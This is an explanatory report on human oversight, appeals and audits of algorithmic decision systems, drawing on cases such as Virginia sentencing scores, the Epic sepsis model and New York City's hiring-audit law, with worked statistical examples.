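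The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, teams' investigation rate was about 60 percentage points higher for low-scoring Black children than for other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The Wisconsin judge also had information that the score lacked, so such information alone cannot explain why the Colorado teams did better. The teams discussed each case as a group and received a risk score without a recommended action. Either difference may have mattered, but the two trials differ in too many ways to tell.

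### The power to override

To override a score well, an officer needs to know what the score leaves out and whether her past overrides were right. She may also override scores more readily for some people than for others.

In 2002, Virginia added a risk score to the sentencing worksheets for many people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. For those with the lowest scores, a ticked box recommended an alternative to jail or prison, or a shorter term. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the score threshold, who were nearly identical apart from the tick. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations. They could reject one without giving a reason, because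 the usual range of sentences remained open to them.

The researchers then compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change. The overall rate of imprisonment stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. Many of these overrides therefore reflect a different aim rather than a mistake about risk. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) find that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

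Other overrides are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, Black defendants' sentences rose relative to white defendants' sentences, partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high scores. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, similarly found that lenient recommendations in bail cases widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others did.

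Officials also have their own reasons for following or rejecting a score. Riley's *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), a study of pretrial officers at work, traces their overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures. Virginia's separate score for people convicted of sex offences could only authorise longer sentences, yet average sentences fell after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover in case someone they had treated leniently reoffended.

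An agency that allows overrides should require a reason for each one and compare how often officers override the same score for different groups.

### Limiting how often a decision aid makes an expert wrong

Some designs instead require the expert to choose from a prediction set, which is a shortlist of possible answers. A doctor might receive three possible skin conditions instead of dozens. Removing wrong answers can raise average accuracy, but if the shortlist omits the right one, a doctor who would have found it alone will get the case wrong. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) proposes a way to limit how often this happens.

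In their method, a classifier gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1. The shortlist contains the answer with the highest score and any other answer that scores at least 1 − λ (here λ controls the length of the list and is not the aversion to harm in the earlier formula). The list has only one answer at λ = 0 and every answer at λ = 1, where the expert is effectively working alone.

Harm is the share of cases that an expert would get right alone but wrong with the shortlist. Richens and colleagues would measure it after deployment, by asking how an expert who used the system would have done without it. Straitouri and colleagues start from what experts do without the system, so a designer can estimate harm before exposing anyone to it. All she needs is a set of old cases with known answers and experts' unaided attempts at them. Suppose she has 1,000 such cases:

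| | Expert right alone | Expert wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer on the shortlist | 770 | 180 |
| Correct answer left off | 30 | 20 |

The shortlist would certainly make experts wrong in 30 cases that they got right alone. Whether it would also spoil some of the 770 depends on how people respond to shorter lists, and Straitouri and colleagues consider two assumptions:

- *Counterfactual monotonicity* means that shortening a list never makes an expert wrong who would have been right with the longer one, as long as the correct answer is still on it. Harm is then exactly 30 in 1,000, or 3%. No experiment can confirm this, because nobody can observe the same expert meeting the same case for the first time under both lists.
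- *Interventional monotonicity* means only that such a shortening never lowers experts' success rate for a given kind of case. Experiments can check this. Experts with the shortlist would then get at least 770 of the top row's 950 cases right and at most 180 wrong, so the shortlist could spoil at most 180. Total harm is between 3% and 21%.

The upper limit is very conservative. At λ = 1, the shortlist has no effect, so it does no harm, but the same calculation gives an upper limit of 20%, the experts' own error rate. Testing the shortlist with real experts can narrow the range. If the experts got 870 of the 950 cases right, the shortlist could have turned at most 80 correct answers into wrong ones, and the upper limit on total harm would fall to 11%.

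The designer then sets a limit on harm and looks for values of λ that stay within it. She uses a statistical method called conformal risk control, which allows for the limited number of test cases by adding one imaginary harmful case. Under the first assumption, with 1,000 test cases and a 3% limit, 29 harmful cases would pass but 30 would fail, because 31 / 1,001 is about 3.1%. The method guarantees that harm stays within the limit only on average over many cases, and only if new cases resemble the test cases.

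Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm in data from two studies of human predictions. A stricter limit on harm requires longer shortlists, which give the expert less help. The method also cannot protect the individual patient whose condition is missing from the list. A hospital could let doctors go outside the list in exceptional cases, but it would then have to test again whether they do so wisely.

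### Whether oversight can excuse a bad system

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm because people generally cannot provide the oversight required, so the laws create false confidence. The promise of human supervision, he says, can lead an agency to adopt a system that would otherwise be unacceptable, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the supervisor. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The EDPS similarly warns that human involvement should not "serve as a means to deflect accountability".

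The usual objection to removing the override is that known errors go uncorrected. In Colorado, a child with no past contact with the agency could receive a low score even when the caller had made a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Officers who cannot override a result, like the assessors who used an Australian aged care tool (see the section on public investigations), must let such an error stand even when they see it.

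The trials offer evidence both for and against human oversight. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the PSA made the judge better at overriding it correctly, which fits Green's doubts about oversight. But following the PSA automatically would have led to more needless bail. Grimon and Mills estimate that the Colorado teams also did better than the score would have done alone, but this estimate comes from simulations because no family's case in the trial was decided by the score.

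Green's argument is strongest when an agency is deciding whether to adopt a system, and the reply is strongest once the system is in use. An agency can therefore keep the override but not count it as a safeguard until it has measured how well it works. The benefits agency could secretly add 50 flags it knows are wrong to its officers' queue. If the officers reject 40 and confirm 10, the agency can expect them to confirm about 760 of the system's own 3,800 false positives, and it should include those 760 people when it assesses the system's harm.

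### Appeal after the decision

To appeal, a person has to know that there was a decision, what it was based on and how to challenge it. Whoever hears the appeal needs the original evidence as well as the score, and the authority to change the decision. An asylum claimant who never sees the summary of her interview cannot point out what it omits, and a judge who reads only that summary may repeat its mistakes.

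Appeals help only the people who make them. If one in ten of the 760 wrongly treated claimants appealed and all of them won, 76 would get their money back and 684 would not. An agency that counted its errors by successful appeals would find only a tenth of them. This is another case of selective labels, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are sound. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that people are often unaware that an AI system is affecting them.

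False negatives are even less likely to lead to appeals. When the Colorado teams decided not to investigate, the family often did not learn that anyone had reported them, so a child who needed help could not contest the decision. Appeals also require work from people who have just lost money or treatment. A benefits agency can reduce that burden by continuing payments until it decides the appeal.

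### Legal rights to human intervention

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

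Britain kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU and has since amended it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, sets out the safeguards in the new Article 22C, which took effect on 5 February 2026. They apply to significant decisions that use personal data and are based solely on automated processing. The organisation must tell the person affected about the decision and let her respond to it, have a human step in and challenge the result. (A later section covers rights to an explanation.)

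These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even when an AI system materially influenced the outcome. A claimant refused by the software alone can use Article 22C to demand that a person look at her case, but if an officer considered the case and then followed the score, she has only whatever appeal rights the benefit rules provide. The 760 claimants whose flags an officer confirmed without opening their files could argue that no human was meaningfully involved, but they would first have to find out that this had happened.

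The gap also gives an agency a reason to add a nominal reviewer. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling does not bind British courts because it came after Britain had left the EU.

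People in Britain may have another way to challenge a decision when a public authority relies on a score. In the 1970s *Tameside* case, a minister had overruled a local council on school admissions. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. Huq argues that this duty to inquire should cover the AI system as well as the facts of the case. An official who relies heavily on a score would then have to find out whether it is suitable and reliable. The benefits agency, whose own records show that three in four flags are wrong, would struggle to defend an officer who treated a flag as proof.

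The test is hard for a claimant to meet, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether that standard is demanding enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it can be, because information about a system's reliability becomes more central as an authority relies more on the system. Either way, the claimant has to bring a court case, and she may not know that there was a score.

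The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the work, which leaves gaps where people cannot get redress. It called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, and argued that whoever is best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. That is often the system's developer, which can currently pass liability on to the organisation that uses the system.

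## Detecting harm that persists

Reviewers and appeals deal with one case at a time, so an agency can have both and still not know how many people its system harms. Finding out requires an audit, which tests the system's decisions and effects against a stated standard. The auditor sets the standard and the baseline, obtains records of decisions and outcomes, measures errors overall and by group, estimates how uncertain the results are, and tracks what happened to the people affected.

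### Fixing the standard

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) compares a harmful system that works as intended to a power plant that runs reliably while polluting its surroundings. An audit for harm therefore needs a standard based on how the system affects people, such as a limit on the share of each group's correctly paid claimants who can face a review.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, written by consultants who sell audits, suggests asking each affected group how the system could fail them. The answers go into a grid with a row for each group and a column for each concern. For example, if a payments company freezes accounts that its software flags as fraudulent, a false flag is a serious problem for the customer, while a missed fraud costs the company money but is hardly noticed by honest customers.

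The auditor also has to decide which differences between people can justify different results. Colorado's insurance regulator faced this question when it drafted tests for racial discrimination in life insurance. The draft required insurers to compare refusals and prices across races, and let them adjust for the type and size of policy and for the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. If a substantial and statistically significant gap remained, the insurer had to investigate further and might have to correct it.

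Whether an audit finds a gap between groups can depend on what it adjusts for. Suppose a benefits system wrongly flags 8% of correctly paid claimants with irregular earnings and 2% of other correctly paid claimants, whatever their ethnic group. If half of minority claimants and a quarter of majority claimants have irregular earnings, the system wrongly flags 5% of the minority and 3.5% of the majority. An auditor who adjusts for irregular earnings will find no gap. Both results are correct, and the audit should include both, because minority claimants still go through needless reviews more often.

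### Estimating the errors that nobody saw

For each claim, the auditor needs the score, the threshold in force that day, the officer's decision and the true outcome. The true outcome is often missing because of selective labels. For example, the benefits agency doesn't know how many of its 95,000 unflagged claims were wrong.

Suppose it makes the random check described earlier, of 1,000 unflagged claims, and finds eight wrong payments. The best estimate is that 0.8% of unflagged claims are wrong, which comes to 760. (The true number in this example is 800, but the agency cannot see that.)

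The estimate is rough because the sample contained only eight wrong payments. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true error rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 0.35% to 1.6%, or some 330 to 1,500 missed cases. At a true rate of 0.35%, only about 2.5% of samples of 1,000 would contain eight or more wrong payments, and at 1.6%, only about 2.5% would contain eight or fewer.

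The agency can now estimate what share of all wrong payments the system catches. The system has found 1,200, which is 78% of the total if it missed 330 and 44% if it missed 1,500. Four times as many checks would roughly halve the uncertainty. If 4,000 checks found 32 wrong payments, the range would shrink to between about 520 and 1,070 missed cases, but the agency would be making almost as many random checks as it now makes reviews. Even if 1,000 checks found no wrong payments, that result would still be consistent with about 350 missed cases.

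The same sample can reveal differences between groups. In the earlier example, the system flagged self-employed claimants four times as often as employees, although both groups had the same error rate. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would include about 484 from the self-employed and 516 from employees. Suppose all eight wrong payments in the sample went to employees. The number of missed cases could then be between 0 and 350 for the self-employed and between 330 and 1,500 for employees. These ranges overlap slightly, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If unflagged claims in both groups were equally likely to be wrong, all eight errors would fall among employees in only about one in 200 such samples.

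An auditor who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. Out of 20 independent comparisons at the 95% confidence level, about one will look significant even if the system treats every group alike. The auditor should therefore choose the main comparisons in advance and check any surprising result on new data.

### Complaints and successful appeals

Complaints cost an agency much less than random checks, and one well-documented complaint can expose a fault that nobody thought to look for. But the number of complaints cannot show how common the fault is, because it also depends on how likely wronged people are to complain.

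Suppose a system wrongly stops 400 payments in one region and 200 in another. If 5% of those affected complain in the first region and 20% in the second, the agency receives 20 complaints from the first and 40 from the second. Judged by complaints, the second region looks twice as bad, although it has half as many errors. Counts of successful appeals can mislead in the same way, as the previous section explained. To correct the counts, the agency would need to know what share of wronged people complain, which it can learn only by finding wronged people another way, such as through a random sample.

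Missed overpayments produce hardly any complaints, because a claimant who knows about one has little reason to report it.

### Following the people affected

A count of errors doesn't show how much harm each one caused. In the Colorado child protection trial, Grimon and Mills used hospital records to see whether children came to harm after the social workers' decisions. A benefits agency could look at rent arrears, debts or hospital visits in the months after a review.

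The agency would also need a comparison group, since some claimants would have fallen behind on rent anyway. Suppose reviews sometimes delay payments, and the agency follows 400 claimants who scored just above the threshold for review and 400 who scored just below it. In the next three months, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second fall into arrears. The two groups differ little apart from the review, so reviews probably put about 5 in every 100 claimants just above the threshold into arrears.

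This estimate has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 9.6 in every 100. If reviews had the same effect on all 5,000 flagged claimants, they would have put about 250 people into arrears, but the number could be from about 20 to 480. The effect could also differ for people with very high scores, who may have less stable incomes. The agency would have good reason to shorten its reviews at once and to follow more people before it decides how much compensation to set aside.

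### Who carries out the audit

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that American and European laws now call for audits of AI but are often vague about what an audit is. What an audit can establish depends largely on who does it and what information they can access.

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published an early framework for companies that audit their own systems before launch. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and illustrated it with an invented company hired to build a child abuse screening tool:

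- In scoping, the auditors ask what the tool is for and whom it could hurt.
- In mapping, they interview the people building it and list the ways it could fail. A false positive could separate a family, and a false negative could leave a child injured or dead.
- In artifact collection, they gather documents on the data and the model. If documents are missing, they ask the engineers to write them or write them themselves.
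- In testing, they try the model on a range of family profiles, to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty.
- In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and draw up a plan to fix the problems.

In this example, the company might cancel the project. A hypothetical photo booth that detects smiles could go ahead once engineers retrained it on more varied faces.

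Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that companies usually keep secret. But Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. An audit before launch also can't examine real outcomes, because the system hasn't yet affected anyone.

Auditing can continue after launch. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes checking each hiring decision for signs of bias and sending suspicious ones to a person. That person would make the final judgement, because a faulty detector could harm the candidates it is supposed to protect. The audit software would use candidates' protected characteristics, such as race, but would never pass them to the system that scores candidates. This method is not established practice.

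Outside auditors are more independent, but what they can show depends on access:

| | What the auditor can see | What the audit can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Code, training data, decisions and staff | Faults before launch, and errors by group afterwards | That the organisation has not played down a problem |
| Outside audit with access | The scores, decisions and outcomes that the organisation provides | How many people the system harmed and how badly, if the outcomes are complete | Harm that the records leave out |
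| Outside test without access | Public documents, and results for test cases | That the system treats certain test cases differently or gets them wrong | How many real people it has harmed |

The health-care cost study described earlier was an outside audit with unusually good access, which is why the researchers could trace a racial gap to the choice of target. Outside testing can work well when researchers have their own cases with known answers. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which researchers submitted photographs to commercial face analysis software and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. But researchers cannot lawfully submit hundreds of invented benefit claims, and they would not see what happened to the real ones.

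### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic sold hospitals a model that scored patients' risk of developing it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using scores and medical records from 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's own figures.

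At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Of those, 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases.

The researchers also compared the model with what doctors did anyway. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. The alerts could therefore have led to earlier treatment for at most 7% of patients with sepsis. A vendor's accuracy figure does not measure this benefit, because it does not compare the model with existing care.

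In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined how the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to about the level of guessing when they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors were already worried, such as orders for tests or drugs. Such a model can be accurate when tested on old records and still give doctors little warning.

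The validation probably contributed to changes in the product. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, made it less reliant on antibiotic orders and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Results from one hospital system cannot establish how the model performed elsewhere, but they show why a hospital should test a product on its own records before relying on it. They also show what outsiders can find when they have both the model's scores and the patients' outcomes.

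### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent "bias audit" every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For each racial group and sex, auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

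Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its result alone, gives that result more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posing as job seekers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might have withheld a bad result.

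Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these documents and found 116 audits in 44 reports up to November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83% were missing race or sex data for some applicants.

Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, its selection rate for women would be 45 / 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If it selected all 20 instead, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They recognise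 that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little to do with real hiring. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers, possibly including none of its own data. And 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of past applications. In some of those, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the results could not show how the tool treats real applicants.

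The required measure can also miss bias when a tool gives scores, because it compares only the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, of whom 18 are men. The official ratio is 1, although men are nine times as likely to get an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, warned before the law took effect that its measure could not reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

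Some auditors check more than the impact ratios that the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also includes criteria for how the employer manages the tool and assesses its risks.

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither number shows how many employers had failed to publish one.

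The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department saw no evidence of widespread violations and said it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. Because the department had rarely looked for violations, its failure to find many is only weak evidence that they were rare.

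The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to record complaints properly and examine audits more closely. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, the department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Better complaint handling will help applicants who suspect a problem, but not those who never learn that a tool rejected them.

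Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to a public archive. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the researchers could find both years' audits for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without the old versions, nobody can check whether a disparity is growing or shrinking.

### Duties to disclose systems and report incidents

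Outsiders cannot audit a system they have never heard of. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 government agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. It was testing whether a member of the public could find out, with fairly simple searches, if an agency used that authority. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed that they did, nine mentioned automation without confirming its use, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automated decisions.

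An agency may have the authority and never use it, so these figures do not prove that 19 agencies were hiding something. The OAIC did not ask the agencies, but it searched outside sources and counted two more agencies as likely users (its detailed results mark three). One agency stated that it did not use AI to make decisions without human oversight, but other documents showed that it used software to calculate fees. The statement may have been true, since simple fee software isn't normally called AI, but a reader could easily have concluded that nothing was automated.

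The OAIC recommended that agencies list the decisions they automate and give examples. A separate Australian duty is due to start on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies when software makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that significantly affect people, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

A duty to disclose works only if somebody checks the disclosures. In August, City & State (2026) reported that another state audit had found that New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or that they are using more tools, and you can't tell which from the list alone.

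Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread breach. Organisations that use the system must tell the provider about serious incidents they identify.

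The duty depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Incident reports suit sudden, visible failures. A biased benefits system may produce thousands of needless reviews, none of which looks like a serious incident by itself, so regulators would also need regular sampling to detect this kind of harm.

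## Tracing a harmful pattern to its cause

An audit can show that a system harms people but may not show why. If a benefits agency wrongly stops payments to self-employed claimants twice as often as to employees, the cause could be an unlawful rule, a broken data feed, too few self-employed people in the training data, or officers who confirm flags without opening the file. Each cause needs a different fix, so an agency that guesses wrong could spend a year improving a model while the unlawful rule it applies stays in place.

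An investigator can work through the possible causes in this order:

| Question | Evidence to collect | Repair if there is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the rule lawful and fit to automate? | The legislation, legal advice, and past cases in which officers used judgement | Stop the system, compensate people, and return the judgement to officers |
| 2. Does the system do what its specification says? | Results for test cases, next to results worked out by hand | Correct the code and rerun every affected case |
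| 3. Were the inputs right? | Payslips, medical notes or other originals for a sample of cases | Repair the data feed and correct the records |
| 4. Does the target measure what the decision is for? | The target and the real aim, side by side for each group | Choose another target and retrain |
| 5. Are errors due to too little data, uninformative features or a biased model? | Errors in each group as the training data grow, and under other kinds of model | Collect more cases, add features or use a more flexible model |
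| 6. Has the population changed? | Group sizes and error rates before and after | Reweight old data, collect new data or add features |
| 7. Does the threshold reflect the costs? | The harm from each kind of mistake, and the true error rate at each score | Move the threshold or soften the action |
| 8. Did review and appeal work? | Planted errors, override rates, and a sample of people who never appealed | Give reviewers more evidence, time and authority |
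| 9. Who knew, and why did it continue? | Minutes, emails, complaints, and interviews with staff at every level | Send warnings to somebody who can stop the system |

The order of the questions matters because a fault near the top of the list can distort the answers further down. If a data feed drops some claimants' wages, the population will seem to have become poorer. An investigator who finds one fault should still finish the list, since a harmful system may have several.

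### Law, code and data

Some rules are lawful but unsuitable for automation. For example, if the law excuses claimants who had a good reason for reporting a change late, an officer has to judge the reason, and software that penalises every late report removes that judgement. Better data cannot fix this problem, just as more accurate software could not have made Robodebt's debts lawful.

Software can also follow its specification and still cause a disaster. Slides by Thomas (2018), a safety engineer at MIT, describe the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw in 1993. The plane's software relied on two signs that it was on the ground: 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The plane landed in a crosswind, one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway instead of spinning. This delayed the wheel brakes by four seconds and the reverse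 thrust by nine, and two people died. The code had no bug, and Airbus's repair was to lower the weight requirement to 2 tons.

Faulty inputs are easy to mistake for real changes in the population. If the share of claimants with irregular earnings doubles in an agency's records, more people may have taken up gig work, or a payroll feed may have started to arrive late, so that steady wages appear as zero one month and double the next. Comparing 50 of these claims with the claimants' payslips would probably show which explanation is right.

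Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to do this when the outcomes of the new cases aren't yet known. They reproduce the observed changes in the population and the data feed on older cases with known outcomes, to estimate how well the model now performs and how much repairing the data would help. Separating population changes from data-feed changes generally improved both estimates, although the faults in their experiments were simulated.

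### Too little data, weak features or the wrong model

A model can make more errors for one group than for another even when its code, inputs and target are sound. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide this gap into three parts. To define the parts, they imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of past cases.

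- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available features would make, because people who look alike in the data turn out differently.
- *Bias* is the error that arises because the typical model's prediction differs from the best possible one. The word has its statistical meaning here and does not imply prejudice.
- *Variance* is the error that arises because predictions change from one training sample to the next.

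If N, B and V stand for the three parts and the subscripts for two groups, the gap in error is:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

The parts of the error are easiest to calculate for scores, where the error is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a wrong payment, 0 for a correct one). For example, a set of employees' claims that look identical to the model might have 10% wrong, and a similar set from self-employed people might have 30% wrong. Half of the possible training samples would produce a model that scores the employees' claims at 0 and the self-employed people's claims at 0.2. The other half would produce a model that scores them at 0.2 and 0.8.

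| | Employees | Self-employed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Bias | (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0 | (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Total error | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

More cases from self-employed people would reduce the variance, and a more flexible model could remove the bias. Neither would reduce the noise, which accounts for half the gap. To reduce it, the agency needs a feature that separates claims the model now treats as identical. If whether a claimant uses an accountant split the self-employed claims into two halves, one with no errors and one with errors in 60% of claims, the noise would fall from 0.21 to 0.12.

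For yes-or-no predictions, the parts of the error must be weighted before they add up to the total. Variance, for example, gets a negative weight where the typical model is wrong, because a model that disagrees with it there is right.

Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have equal expected errors in both only if it gets more information or predicts worse than it could for some people. Methods that force error rates to be equal usually do so by making predictions worse. This is hard to defend in a hospital, where it could mean worse predictions for one group of patients and no improvement for the other.

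The parts are difficult to measure in practice. Developers can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled data, but noise is much harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues tried several methods on census records of 32,561 people, with a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. One method estimated the noise for men at between 10% and 19%, and another at between 0.1% and 4%. These ranges do not overlap, so an agency should not base a decision on a single estimate of noise.

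A learning curve is a more practical tool. It shows how the error in each group falls as the number of training cases, n, grows. The curve often fits the formula αn^(−β) + δ, where δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In the census example, the gap between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives. With the full training set, the false positive rates were 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, a gap of about 8 points, so more data of the same kind would do little to narrow that gap.

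When more data won't help, the investigator can look for the types of cases where the gap is widest. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men, in which case more detailed job categories could help. They also used notes from 25,879 intensive care patients to predict deaths in hospital. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so a hospital might start by collecting more information about cancer patients.

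The method assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, and Chen and colleagues deliberately leave aside historical bias in them. Splitting the error cannot reveal a poor proxy, such as health-care cost, or a gap in the data caused by selective labels. An investigator should therefore settle questions about inputs and targets before splitting the error.

### A change in who is assessed

Sometimes a system works tolerably for years and then gets worse. Either the agency is assessing different people, or the model now makes more errors about the same kinds of people. Often both have happened. In this example, all the figures refer to correctly paid claimants:

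| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steady earners, as a share of claimants | 80% | 60% |
| Steady earners wrongly flagged | 2% | 2% |
| Irregular earners, as a share of claimants | 20% | 40% |
| Irregular earners wrongly flagged | 10% | 14% |
| All claimants wrongly flagged | 3.6% | 6.8% |

The overall rate rose by 3.2 percentage points, from 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6% to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 14 = 6.8%. The portion of the rise attributed to the new mix of claimants depends on whether the investigator changes the mix or the group rates first.

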